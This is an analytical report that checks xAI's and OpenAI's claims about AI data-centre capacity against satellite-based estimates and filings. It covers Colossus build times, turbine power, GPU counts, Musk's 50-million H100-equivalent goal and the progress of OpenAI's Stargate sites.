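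The build times are accurate only if the count starts at a particular point. If the first cluster came online around 19 October 2025, SpaceX's 91-day build began around 20 July, more than four months after xAI bought the warehouse. Ontiveros and colleagues mention a Musk post that showed some racks already installed in July, so SpaceX probably started counting when the equipment went in. The first cluster took about seven and a half months from purchase to operation. That is still much faster than the industry benchmark SpaceX cited, about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre, but the benchmark is for undeveloped land and xAI began with a finished building.

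The 64-day figure for the second cluster also excludes some time. Epoch AI's images indicate that the cluster started between 13 January and 6 April 2026, 86 to 169 days after the first, so SpaceX must have begun counting well after the first cluster was running.

The filing also states, in the present tense, that the two sites "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". Colossus 1 accounts for about 300 megawatts and the first two stages of Colossus 2 for 430, a total of 730, so about two-thirds of the third stage must already have been working for the figure to be accurate. SpaceX filed this version on 1 June, and Epoch AI counts the whole third stage as operational two weeks later. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites combined rose from 830 megawatts of IT power in April to 1,286 in June, so a gigawatt around the filing date is plausible.

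On the same page, SpaceX makes a more doubtful claim, that xAI was the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". "Coherent" suggests that the chips can all work on one job. But the gigawatt in the filing is the total for two sites, and SpaceX had recently contracted to rent out all of one of them.

### Turbines and the grid

Colossus 2 could grow quickly because xAI powered it with turbines instead of waiting for a utility connection. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that the site had no utility power in mid-May 2026. All its electricity came from Southaven, where satellite images showed an estimated 59 turbines with a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts. Many were mounted on trailers. In 2025, Solaris, one of the main suppliers, expected to have just over 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, including the turbines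 at Colossus 1.

This approach has led to a federal lawsuit under the Clean Air Act, in which the Department of Justice intervened to keep the gas plant running, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Mississippi granted a permit in March 2026 for 41 permanent generators with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, and later upheld it. Cleanview reported that xAI had not yet installed any of them.

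The known power supply looks too small for Epoch AI's latest estimate, which puts the site's peak demand in October at about 1,680 megawatts. The turbines visible in May totaled 1,300 megawatts. Either xAI added several hundred megawatts over the summer or the site was not running every chip at full power on hot days. Cool weather would narrow the gap, but the computers alone need 1,246 megawatts, which would leave almost no spare turbines to cover repairs.

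xAI has begun to connect the site to the grid. On 20 August 2026 the TVA's board approved "more than 100 MW" for it, and a TVA official said SpaceXAI would build the necessary lines and transformers itself. On 29 November Musk posted that a new 500-kilovolt connection would provide almost a gigawatt more. That is up to ten times the minimum the board had approved, and Voltgrid News found no statement from TVA or MLGW confirming it. Musk gave no date for the power to start flowing.

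### A million GPUs

In December 2024, while expanding Colossus from 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs, xAI raised its plan for Memphis to a million. In September 2026, Musk said Colossus 2 was already running 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026). He said three further batches of 220,000 GB300s would follow by the end of the year.

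Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, put the resulting total at nearly 1.44 million. The figures add up exactly if Colossus 1 is included:

| | GPUs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| Colossus 2 in late September 2026 | 550,000 | 780,000 |
| Batch due the same weekend | 220,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Batch due at the end of November | 220,000 | 1,220,000 |
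| Batch due by the end of December | 220,000 | 1,440,000 |

So by Musk's count, xAI was 22% short of a million GPUs in late September, and the first new batch would bring the total to exactly a million. Epoch AI's estimate for 28 October suggests that the batch was not running a month later. The estimate implies about 580,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, close to the 550,000 Musk had already counted and well below the 770,000 he expected after that weekend.

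The evidence against the batch is inconclusive. With 770,000 GPUs, Colossus 2 would need about 1,740 megawatts of IT power, which is 1.4 times Epoch AI's estimate but within the normal error of its method. Still, the most likely number of GPUs at the two sites in late October, nearly two years after the plan, was about 810,000.

xAI did better against its plan in computing power than in number of GPUs. In December 2024 Colossus consisted of H100s and H200s, which have the same peak speed, so a million such GPUs would have equaled a million H100-equivalents. xAI passed that mark between April and mid-June 2026, when Epoch AI's estimate for the two sites rose from 832,000 to 1.39 million. By late October they had 1.75 million H100-equivalents, because each Blackwell GPU counts as two and a half of the older chips.

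### Who uses the chips

xAI built both sites to train its Grok models, but other companies now rent much of the capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors, agreed to use all of Colossus 1. Anthropic described it as more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs. A passage of the S-1 quoted in cachecow's forum thread *SpaceX S-1* states that the agreement also covers part of Colossus 2 and runs through May 2029.

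Epoch AI lists Anthropic, Cursor, Reflection and SpaceXAI itself as users of Colossus 2. Cursor makes an AI coding tool, and Reflection is a start-up that develops AI models. Google began leasing 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX in October, but Epoch AI doesn't list it as a user of either site.

Anthropic's contract covers about 325,000 GPUs, or 42% of the 780,000 that Musk counted in September. If Google's chips are also in Memphis, the two tenants together have 56%. Anthropic's share of the computing power is smaller, roughly 30% of the October total, because most of its GPUs are the older ones at Colossus 1.

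In January, Musk presented Colossus 2 as a training cluster, and SpaceX told investors that it was training Grok-5 there. By November, Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel expected SpaceX to become the world's biggest AI cloud company (*Elon Is Doing It Again*, 2026). Only the part of Colossus 2 that SpaceX does not rent out is relevant to how large a model xAI itself could train, and SpaceX has not published the size of that part.

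### Musk's forecast for January 2027

Colossus 2 is now the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's ranking, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power, ahead of New Carlisle at 1,037. Winer (2026), in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, compared it with the publicly known AI sites in the European Union's 27 countries, which together should have about 1,074 megawatts by the end of 2026.

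On 6 December 2026, Musk replied to a post citing the 1,246-megawatt figure, writing that the site "will be ~double that number within ~30 days". That would be about 2.5 gigawatts of IT power in early January 2027. Epoch AI projects 1,776 megawatts for the first quarter of 2027, 43% above the figure in the post.

The forecast roughly fits Musk's September schedule. Adding all three batches would give Colossus 2 about 1.2 million GPUs and 2.7 gigawatts, slightly more than double. Epoch AI projects much slower growth. The 1,776 megawatts it projects would be just enough for the 770,000 GPUs Musk had expected at the site by the end of September 2026.

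xAI may have added chips since Epoch AI's image of 28 October, so the site may already be larger than the number Musk wants to double. But even counting from that date, xAI would have only 69 days to add 1,246 megawatts. Its fastest growth so far came between 6 April and 15 June, when it added 456 megawatts in 70 days. It would have to build 2.8 times as fast as that.

Power is the other obstacle. The turbines visible in May and the grid connection Musk described in November would supply about 2.3 gigawatts, less than the doubled computers would need even without cooling. At the October ratio, the whole site would need about 3.4 gigawatts. The supply could cover that if the 1.2-gigawatt permanent plant ran alongside the temporary turbines instead of replacing them and the grid connection were already complete.

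Musk's forecast was for 2.5 gigawatts of IT power, the power used by the computers themselves, since the post he quoted used that measure. Epoch AI's projection converts to about 2.4 gigawatts of facility power, but comparing the forecast with that figure makes it look closer to the projection than it is.

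## xAI's goal of 50 million H100-equivalents in five years

In July 2025, Musk wrote on X that xAI aimed to have "50 million in units of H100 equivalent-AI compute" online within five years, with "much better power-efficiency". Tom's Hardware quoted the post in *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million 'H100 equivalent' AI GPUs*. xAI's only working site at the time was Colossus 1, with 276,000 H100-equivalents, so the goal was 181 times that capacity.

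The deadline is July 2030. Before then, outsiders can work out how fast xAI's chip fleet has to grow, how much power and money that takes, and whether the company is on schedule.

### What the wording leaves open

Musk named a company, an amount, a unit and a date, and "online" suggests chips that are running rather than on order. But he didn't say which numerical precision to use when comparing chips, and that choice could change the count several times over. Nvidia's newest chips gain most at 4-bit precision, which the H100 doesn't support. Tom's Hardware lists the Rubin chip at 50 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 4 bits and the H100 at 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits. Anyone who compared those two speeds would count each Rubin as 25 H100s and could declare the goal met with two million chips. The calculations below use 8-bit speeds.

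He also didn't say whether chips that xAI rents to others count toward the goal. The two Colossus sites had about 1.75 million H100-equivalents in late November 2026. If the chips Google rents are also at those sites, xAI had about 0.95 million left for its own use after Anthropic's and Google's shares.

xAI's stated goal also leaves open whether the chips must be at one site. Fifty million H100-equivalents would be 34 times what Colossus 2 holds now. On Pilz and colleagues' trend, the leading machine of 2030 would have about 20 million, so a single cluster of 50 million would be far above it. A fleet of that size spread over many sites would be easier to build and power.

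Musk repeated the number in August 2025, writing that it was "about right" and adding "Eventually, billions", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk doubles down on goal of 50 million H100-equivalent GPUs* (2025). "About right" reads more like a forecast than a commitment, and the claim about billions can't be tested because it has no date.

A remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was even less of a target. A few days before Musk's first post, Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring more than a million GPUs online that year and that his team should now work out "how to 100x that lol". He gave no date, chip type or source of money, so all we can learn about OpenAI's plans from the remark is that he wanted many more chips. Another post on X multiplied 100 million GPUs by $30,000 to get $3 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will own 'well over 1 million GPUs'* (2025)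 discussed that sum at length, and five weeks later Tom's Hardware was describing Altman's "vision of bringing 100 million GPUs online".

### Errors in the press coverage

Tom's Hardware converted Musk's goal to 50 exaFLOP/s, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk says xAI will have 50 million 'H100 equivalent' Nvidia GPUs* repeated the figure, which is too low by a factor of a thousand. One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16 bits, so 50 million would perform about 5 × 10²², or 50 zettaFLOP/s. Fifty exaFLOP/s would take only 50,000 H100s, half the number xAI said it was running in September 2024.

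The slip didn't affect the article's estimates of how many chips the goal needs, but those estimates have other problems. Tom's Hardware guessed that 650,000 of Nvidia's future Feynman Ultra chips would be enough in 2029. That is fewer GPUs than xAI already has. Tom's Hardware assumed that speed doubles with every generation and started from a B300 that is twice as fast as a B200, but Epoch AI counts the two as equal at 8 bits.

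The power estimates are also low because they include only the GPUs. Tom's Hardware multiplied 50 million H100s by 700 watts and got 35 gigawatts. Each H100 at Colossus 1 needed 1,390 watts when the rest of the computing equipment is included, which would bring the total to about 70 gigawatts. The article's estimate of 4.7 gigawatts for Feynman chips also leaves out that equipment.

### The growth rate

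The yearly growth that a target requires is

growth per year = (target ÷ current fleet)^(1 ÷ years left)

xAI had 0.276 million H100-equivalents in July 2025, so reaching 50 million in five years required its compute to grow 2.8 times a year. From 1.75 million in late November 2026, with 3.65 years left, the required growth is 2.5 times a year. If only the chips that xAI uses itself count, the required growth is about 3 times a year.

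xAI is ahead of schedule so far. Steady growth of 2.8 times a year would have brought it to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents by late October 2026, but it had 1.75 million. Its fleet had grown about 4.3-fold a year since the goal was set.

Part of that growth came from adding GPUs, whose number rose about 3.5-fold, from 230,000 to roughly 810,000, and the rest came from switching to Blackwells. xAI can repeat the gain from switching chips only when Nvidia or another supplier has a similarly large improvement to sell.

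Growth was also easier from a small base. xAI could start with an empty factory, a warehouse, a disused power plant and rented turbines, and it needed only a small part of Nvidia's output. It added about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in fifteen months. If its total grew 2.5 times a year to reach 50 million on schedule, it would have to add 30 million, or 20 times as many, in the final twelve months.

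Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had put deliveries at roughly 15 million that November. xAI's goal is about two and a half times the end-of-2025 stock, and its purchases in the final year alone would be one and a half times that stock. The goal is less extreme than it sounds because the world's stock is also growing quickly. If that stock only doubled every year, it would reach about 470 million by July 2030, and xAI would need 11% of it, up from about 3% at the end of 2025.

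### The power and the money

Colossus 2 draws 1,246 megawatts of IT power for 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or 0.84 kilowatts each. At that efficiency, 50 million H100-equivalents would need 42 gigawatts of IT power. At Epoch AI's figure of $32,000 each, they would cost $1.6 trillion, including the buildings.

Both figures should fall as chips improve. Colossus 1 had 0.72 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had 1.18 million in October 2026, an improvement of 26% a year. xAI has to buy many of the chips before 2030, and those will be less efficient than the chips available that year. But if the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of the chips would arrive in the final year. Allowing for these purchase dates, the fleet would need about 24 gigawatts.

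The last row of the table assumes that the whole fleet averages three million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the efficiency Epoch AI expects at the Shackelford County site in late 2028. Facility power is 1.35 times IT power, the ratio at Colossus 2, and the cost is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

| Chip efficiency | IT power | Facility power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at Colossus 2 today | 42 GW | 57 GW | $1.6 trillion |
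| Improving 26% a year | 24 GW | 32 GW | $0.9 trillion |
| As projected for late 2028 | 17 GW | 23 GW | $0.6 trillion |

The cost column is less reliable than the power columns because it assumes a flat price per gigawatt, which makes computing cheaper only as fast as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI has measured a faster improvement in AI chips' performance per dollar, about 37% a year. Applying that rate to the hardware alone would lower the middle estimate to about $800 billion. Recent rack prices suggest a higher cost, and at Foxconn's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt for the next generation, 24 gigawatts would cost $1.1 trillion.

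For comparison, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts.

The middle case also provides checkpoints:

| Date | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 (estimated actual) | 1.75 million | 1.6 GW |
| July 2027 | 3.2 million | 2.7 GW |
| July 2028 | 8 million | 5.7 GW |
| July 2029 | 20 million | 12 GW |
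| July 2030 | 50 million | 24 GW |

Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1,776 megawatts in the first quarter of 2027. With today's chips, that capacity plus Colossus 1 would equal about 2.4 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly what xAI needs by the end of March to stay on schedule. So xAI could miss Musk's more aggressive forecasts for this winter and still be on course for 2030.

### Ten gigawatts, then thirteen

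Since the summer of 2026, Musk has mostly stated his goals in gigawatts. In early August, *Илон Маск заявил о росте вычислительных мощностей SpaceX* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported a goal of more than 10 gigawatts and up to two million Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2027. Musk told SpaceX employees much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027*. The reports described the increase as fivefold, sevenfold or tenfold. The sevenfold figure is relative to the 1.4 gigawatts that Tom's Hardware gave as the capacity of the existing sites.

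The goal had grown by late October, when Musk was "highly confident" of building 10 gigawatts in 2027 alone, on top of 3 gigawatts that Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* described as existing. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that the two Colossus sites had 1.6 gigawatts of IT power, or about 2.1 gigawatts of facility power. The sites would draw 3 gigawatts if xAI installed every batch of GPUs that Musk had promised by the end of December, so the baseline was partly a forecast.

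At today's efficiency, 13 gigawatts would run 15 million H100-equivalents if Musk means IT power and 11 million if he means facility power. The 2030 goal requires about 4.8 million by the end of 2027. xAI could miss the 13-gigawatt target by more than half and still be ahead of the pace needed for the 2030 goal.

Knuhtsen and colleagues, of SemiAnalysis, make the best case for the new target. On 3 November 2026 they counted 3.6 gigawatts under construction at several sites and had identified more than 9 gigawatts in all. They also reported an additional order of 5 to 10 gigawatts for 2027, which was circulating among suppliers as early as June. By their account, xAI finished a new building at Colossus 2, nicknamed MiniHard, in about five months, and a site across the Mississippi border will take about four. If xAI can keep building that fast, it doesn't need to have started most of the 2027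 capacity yet.

The identified capacity, however, includes sites at very different stages. Knuhtsen and colleagues found over 8 gigawatts of power, somewhat less than the data-centre capacity, and they note that xAI often finds electricity for a site after construction has begun. Adding ten gigawatts in a year would also be more than four times xAI's fastest pace so far, when it added 456 megawatts in 70 days last spring. If xAI completes the 3.6 gigawatts under construction on time, it would have enough for the 2030 goal's checkpoint at the end of 2027, but well short of Musk's 13 gigawatts.

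### Colossus 3

Most of the capacity for 2029 and 2030 has no site yet. The largest proposal is a campus near Willcox in Cochise County, Arizona, which Musk named Colossus 3 on 27 November 2026. SpaceX has asked for up to 6 gigawatts, nearly two-thirds of the highest demand recorded by Arizona Public Service, a utility with about 1.5 million customers. The application covers up to nine buildings in four phases, according to ServerNews' *6 ГВт для ИИ в аризонских пустынях* (2026).

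SpaceX announced the campus on 12 November, together with a smaller one at Starbase, Texas. *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (Occhino, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $50 billion for Arizona and more than $24 billion for Texas. These budgets can't cover the same things, because Arizona's is $8 billion per gigawatt of power supply and Texas's is about $32 billion, based on its permit for 750 megawatts of gas turbines. The Texas figure is close to the cost of a site including its chips.

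Six gigawatts of facility power would support about 4.4 gigawatts of computers. At Epoch AI's rates, the buildings, land and utility connections would cost $53 billion, and the complete site, including chips, would cost about $170 billion. The $50 billion would therefore cover roughly the whole campus without chips, or a first part of it with chips.

If SpaceX builds all 6 gigawatts and that figure is facility power, Colossus 3 would hold 5 million H100-equivalents at today's efficiency, or 13 million at the efficiency expected for late 2028. Even 13 million is only about a quarter of Musk's goal, so he would need several more sites of this size.

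The project is still at the "announced" stage. The county's planning commission is due to vote on 9 December, and Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, has asked it to wait. *Elon Musk picks a big name for massive AI data center* (Migoya, 2026) reported questions about power, water and the effect on the community. The state's utility regulator must approve the electricity contracts, and environmental, water and geological agencies must review the application, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The nearby Apache power station would have to grow from about 1 gigawatt to more than 6. The local broadcaster KJZZ reported that gas turbines would make up the shortfall until the expansion is finished, but SpaceX hasn't confirmed this for Arizona.

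### Whether xAI can keep up the pace

xAI has more ways to pay than it did in 2025. It belongs to a listed company that can sell new shares, and its AI business produced more than half of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Musk told employees that a watt of computing would bring in $30 to $50 a year, so 10 gigawatts would earn $300 to $500 billion. Current contracts support the rate. Anthropic pays about $27 a year per watt of IT power and Google about $44, if its GPUs are GB300s.

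It is much less certain that customers would pay those prices for ten or twenty times the capacity. Both tenants are paying for scarce chips at short notice, and both can leave within months. In the middle case above, the final year alone would cost about $460 billion. That is more than three times what Meta expects to spend on all its equipment and buildings in 2026, and about 36 times what SpaceX's AI business spent in 2025. Investors may also lose patience. By the time Tom's Hardware reported the 10-gigawatt goal, SpaceX's market value had fallen by nearly $570 billion in under two months.

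Chip supply is another limit. No supplier has publicly promised xAI anything close to 30 million H100-equivalents in one year, and every other large AI company will be bidding for the same production. Musk plans to address this with TeraFab, a chip factory in Texas that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe as a project of more than 10 gigawatts. It would have to be producing in volume by about 2029 to help much.

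Power and permits may be harder to get than they were in Memphis. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* describes xAI's project as the first major data centre to make its own power on site, and puts the generating capacity for both sites at about 1.5 gigawatts in May 2026. The 2030 fleet would need about 32 gigawatts, and local governments now know what to expect. Occhino reported that in November, voters opposed data-centre development in 37 of 38 local ballot contests with complete counts. Commissioners in Cameron County, Texas, voted 3–2 against pursuing a ten-year tax exemption for the Starbase site. The state's next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to freeze approvals until lawmakers pass new protections. SpaceX did avoid one obstacle at the Starbase site, because the land had moved from Brownsville's jurisdiction to the city of Starbase's before Brownsville adopted a moratorium.

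On this evidence, xAI has a good chance of staying on schedule through 2027 and perhaps into 2028. But it looks more likely to miss the full goal than to meet it, because at least four-fifths of the chips are due in the last two years and depend on sites, power, suppliers and customers that xAI doesn't yet have.

### Tesla's 100 exaFLOP/s

Musk's car company, Tesla, published a similar projection in June 2023. Its chart showed Tesla's computing power reaching 100 exaFLOP/s by October 2024, equal to about 300,000 A100s or 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The chart also marked the start of production of Dojo, a supercomputer built from chips Tesla designed.

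Dojo supplied little of the projected 100 exaFLOP/s. In the summer of 2024, Musk expected it to provide only about 8,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year, 8% of the projected total. Tesla bought Nvidia chips instead, and in its report for the fourth quarter of 2024 it described a Texas cluster called Cortex with about 50,000 H100s. Cortex alone provided half of the 100 exaFLOP/s, roughly two months after the target date. Tesla also had other Nvidia GPUs, which brought its total closer to the target, but it is unclear whether Tesla reached the target on time.

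Musk repeated the 50-million goal in August 2025. That same month he shut down Tesla's Dojo team and called the second version of Dojo "an evolutionary dead end". In January 2026 he said Tesla would resume work on a third version.

The projection was much more accurate for Tesla's total computing power than for Dojo, because Tesla could buy from Nvidia when its own chips fell behind. xAI could do the same if TeraFab is late, but Nvidia would need to have tens of millions of H100-equivalents to spare. Tesla's target was also only 16 months away and needed the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, one five-hundredth of what Musk wants by 2030.

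## OpenAI: a million GPUs in 2025 and ten gigawatts for Stargate

On 20 July 2025, in the post that ended with his joke about 100 million GPUs, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would have "well over 1 million GPUs brought online" by the end of that year (quoted in Tom's Hardware, 2025). OpenAI's larger promise of 2025 was Stargate, its $500 billion data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank. The GPU claim is checkable, but Stargate's goal is harder to check because OpenAI has reworded it several times.

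### A million GPUs by the end of 2025

OpenAI later reported its compute in gigawatts, not GPUs. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the totals at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025.

Converting 1.9 gigawatts into a number of GPUs requires an average power per GPU. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has 1.48 Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) for every Blackwell. Including its share of the power used by other computing equipment, a Hopper draws 1,453 watts and a Blackwell 2,090. A Hopper counts as one H100-equivalent and a Blackwell as 2.53, so the average is 1.62 per chip.

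Power per GPU = (1.48 × 1,453 + 1 × 2,090) ÷ 2.48 = about 1,710 watts

GPUs = 1.9 gigawatts ÷ 1,710 watts = about 1.11 million

H100-equivalents = 1.11 million × 1.62 = about 1.80 million

Epoch AI's full model gives a slightly lower median of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, partly because it includes older A100s, which this mix leaves out. But including A100s would raise the number of GPUs, because each draws only about 930 watts. If they used 100 of OpenAI's 1,900 megawatts, the count would rise by about 50,000.

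Altman's claim was therefore probably true, although "well over" was generous for a total that was most likely 10–20% above a million. The total may still have been below a million. Epoch AI's 90% interval, 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, converts to between 770,000 and 1.35 million GPUs, and its separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending converts to almost exactly a million. Epoch AI also gives 10% odds that the 1.9 gigawatts were facility power, in which case a typical allowance for cooling would cut the count to about 800,000.

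The claim fails if "brought online by the end of this year" means GPUs added during 2025. OpenAI's capacity grew by 1.3 gigawatts that year, enough for only about 900,000 GPUs even if all of them had been Hoppers, which draw less power than Blackwells.

Altman was also predicting only a short way ahead. If OpenAI's power capacity grew at a steady rate through 2025, about 1.1 gigawatts was already running when he wrote the post, nearly 60% of the year-end total. Much of the rest must have been on order or waiting for installation.

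OpenAI's cloud partners own nearly all of these GPUs, which were spread over many sites. In January 2026, only two buildings were running at Abilene, OpenAI's flagship campus. Together they held 100,000 GPUs, less than a tenth of OpenAI's total.

The same conversion will be less reliable for the end of 2026, because OpenAI now also buys chips from AMD and Cerebras. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar reported the first test results for Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed to run its models. As such chips spread, Nvidia's sales mix will be a poorer guide to OpenAI's fleet, and a count of "GPUs" will omit part of it.

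### From investing to securing

OpenAI and SoftBank announced Stargate on 21 January 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described it as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion" over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and the other initial shareholders were Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The written announcement did not give a planned capacity in gigawatts.

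OpenAI described the goal differently in each of its next three major updates:

| Date | What OpenAI said the goal was | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | To invest $500 billion | Four years, so January 2029 |
| July 2025 | To invest $500 billion "into 10 gigawatts" | The same four years |
| September 2025 | To secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts | End of 2025 |
| April 2026 | To secure 10 gigawatts | 2029 |

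The original goal was to invest money in building. The January announcement uses the word "secure" only in reference to American leadership in AI.

OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) added the ten-gigawatt figure in July and attributed it to the White House announcement. The figure probably came from dividing Stargate's $500 billion by the cost of a gigawatt, which OpenAI executives put at around $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*.

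OpenAI (2025) shifted to "securing" in September, when it announced five more sites. By then it had planned nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and over $400 billion of investment, and it said it was on a clear path to securing the rest of its target by the end of the year, "ahead of schedule". People following the news could easily have expected more than contracts. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. 'Stargate' datacenters*, reported from the Abilene event that the partners had promised "to reach" the target by the end of 2025.

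OpenAI missed its ten-gigawatt target for Stargate. It had secured about 7.5 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to a report in The Information summarised in Chen's *Stargate delays push OpenAI to seek cloud compute alternatives*.

On 29 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed 10 gigawatts. Its post, *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), said it had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. That fits the reported 7.5 gigawatts, since the two add up to about 10.5. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that the milestone referred to signed contracts. OpenAI compared its progress only with 2029, when it now said it had promised to have the capacity secured. It was up to four months late by the deadline it had set the previous September. The April post didn't mention the $500 billion.

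Very little of the 10 gigawatts was running. Twelve days before the announcement, Epoch AI counted 0.6 gigawatts of facility power in operation at the Stargate sites, all of it at Abilene. Only two of the four buildings it counted were working, so the true figure was closer to 0.3 gigawatts.

The name Stargate also came to cover more. In January 2025 it referred to a company with four shareholders. By July OpenAI was calling it an "overarching AI infrastructure platform" that included its deals with CoreWeave, and by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law, it had become a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data-centre plans. A contract that would once have been separate from Stargate could now count towards its target. OpenAI published no list of the contracts behind the 10 gigawatts, so outsiders can't tell how many of them the original venture would have included.

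This change also explains why two accounts of Stargate seem to conflict. In early 2026 Chen described the joint company as dormant, with no dedicated team and no facilities under development. Epoch AI's satellite images from February to April showed activity at seven sites, which Oracle, SoftBank and their developers were building under separate agreements with OpenAI.

### Seven sites, one of them running

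The seven Stargate sites in Epoch AI's April survey add up to just over 9 gigawatts of planned facility power. The table combines the survey with later evidence where available.

| Site | Planned power | Work began | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | Six of eight buildings confirmed running, the other two probably running (November 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Under construction, no chips (November 2026) |
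| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Under construction (September 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Steel frame of first building up (March 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Foundations (February 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Foundations (March 2026) |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | Some land cleared (February 2026) |

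Abilene is close to complete, a little after the third-quarter date that Epoch AI projected in April. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there when the site was smaller. But construction at Abilene began more than six months before the Stargate announcement. None of the sites that OpenAI and its partners started after the announcement was running when Epoch AI last described it.

By the original standard, Stargate has built roughly 12% of its 10 gigawatts with 47% of the four years gone. That doesn't mean it will fail, because large sites come online late in their construction. Epoch AI projects that all the others except Lordstown, which has no projected date, will be complete in the last quarter of 2028, just before the January 2029 deadline. A site due at the end of that quarter would miss the deadline if it slipped by more than a few weeks. Even if all seven sites finished on time, they would total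 slightly less than 10 gigawatts.

If OpenAI meant IT power, the shortfall would be larger. At Shackelford County's ratio of 1.4 gigawatts of IT power to 2 gigawatts of facility power, the seven sites together would have about 6.5 gigawatts of IT power.

The dollar target depends just as much on how one counts. The seven sites would cost around $280 billion at Epoch AI's 2025 rate of about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, or about $465 billion at the $50 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI's executives use. Abilene, Stargate's only finished campus, comes to $31 billion at Epoch AI's current rate. That is less than a third of the $100 billion that the partners were to begin deploying "immediately", although they have also spent money on land, buildings and equipment elsewhere.

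Power for the Shackelford County site became more certain only in November 2026, when the energy company VoltaGrid received a permit for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts, according to Thomas (2026) in Cleanview's newsletter. Construction was already well underway, but VoltaGrid's earlier permit covered only 709 megawatts, about a third of what Epoch AI expects the campus to need.

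OpenAI's promises for the two SoftBank sites were more specific and have held up worse. In September 2025 it said Lordstown was on track to operate in 2026, and that Lordstown and Milam County together could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months (by March 2027). Five months later, Epoch AI could see no large-scale data-centre construction at Lordstown, which is mainly a factory for AI servers and other equipment. The town has since banned future data centres. At Milam County, regulatory filings indicated the builder would deliver the first building by October 2026, but Epoch AI does not expect the full 1.2 gigawatts until the end of 2028, about 21 months after OpenAI's date.

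### What OpenAI dropped and what it leased

The September 2025 plan also included a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene, part of the 5.5 gigawatts that OpenAI said its Oracle sites could deliver. OpenAI later dropped the expansion, and Microsoft took the neighbouring site.

Microsoft stepped in again in Norway. It took over OpenAI's planned lease in Narvik from the developer Nscale, and OpenAI will rent computing capacity there from Microsoft, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*, which relayed a Financial Times report. OpenAI may therefore still use chips at Narvik.

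OpenAI put its planned British site on hold in spring 2026 and blamed restrictive regulations and high energy costs. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, disagreed, telling the Financial Times that the only thing that had changed since the commitments was "the financing environment for OpenAI".

Money also explains why OpenAI stopped trying to own its sites. Chen wrote that its executives had scouted locations in the United States and explored borrowing billions for large campuses, but shelved the plans because lenders were wary of a company that was losing money and had no proven long-term business model. In January 2026, Friar presented the result as a strategy, writing that OpenAI was "keeping the balance sheet light, partnering rather than owning". Both explanations can be true. Renting spares OpenAI the cost of construction, and it was also the option that remained when OpenAI could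 not easily borrow to build.

The SoftBank site in Texas is an example of the new arrangement. After arguing for months over who would control it, OpenAI and SoftBank agreed that SoftBank would own and develop the data centre, while OpenAI would design it and operate it on a long lease. OpenAI shares construction risks and cost overruns with Oracle, so it bears some of the risk of ownership without being the owner.

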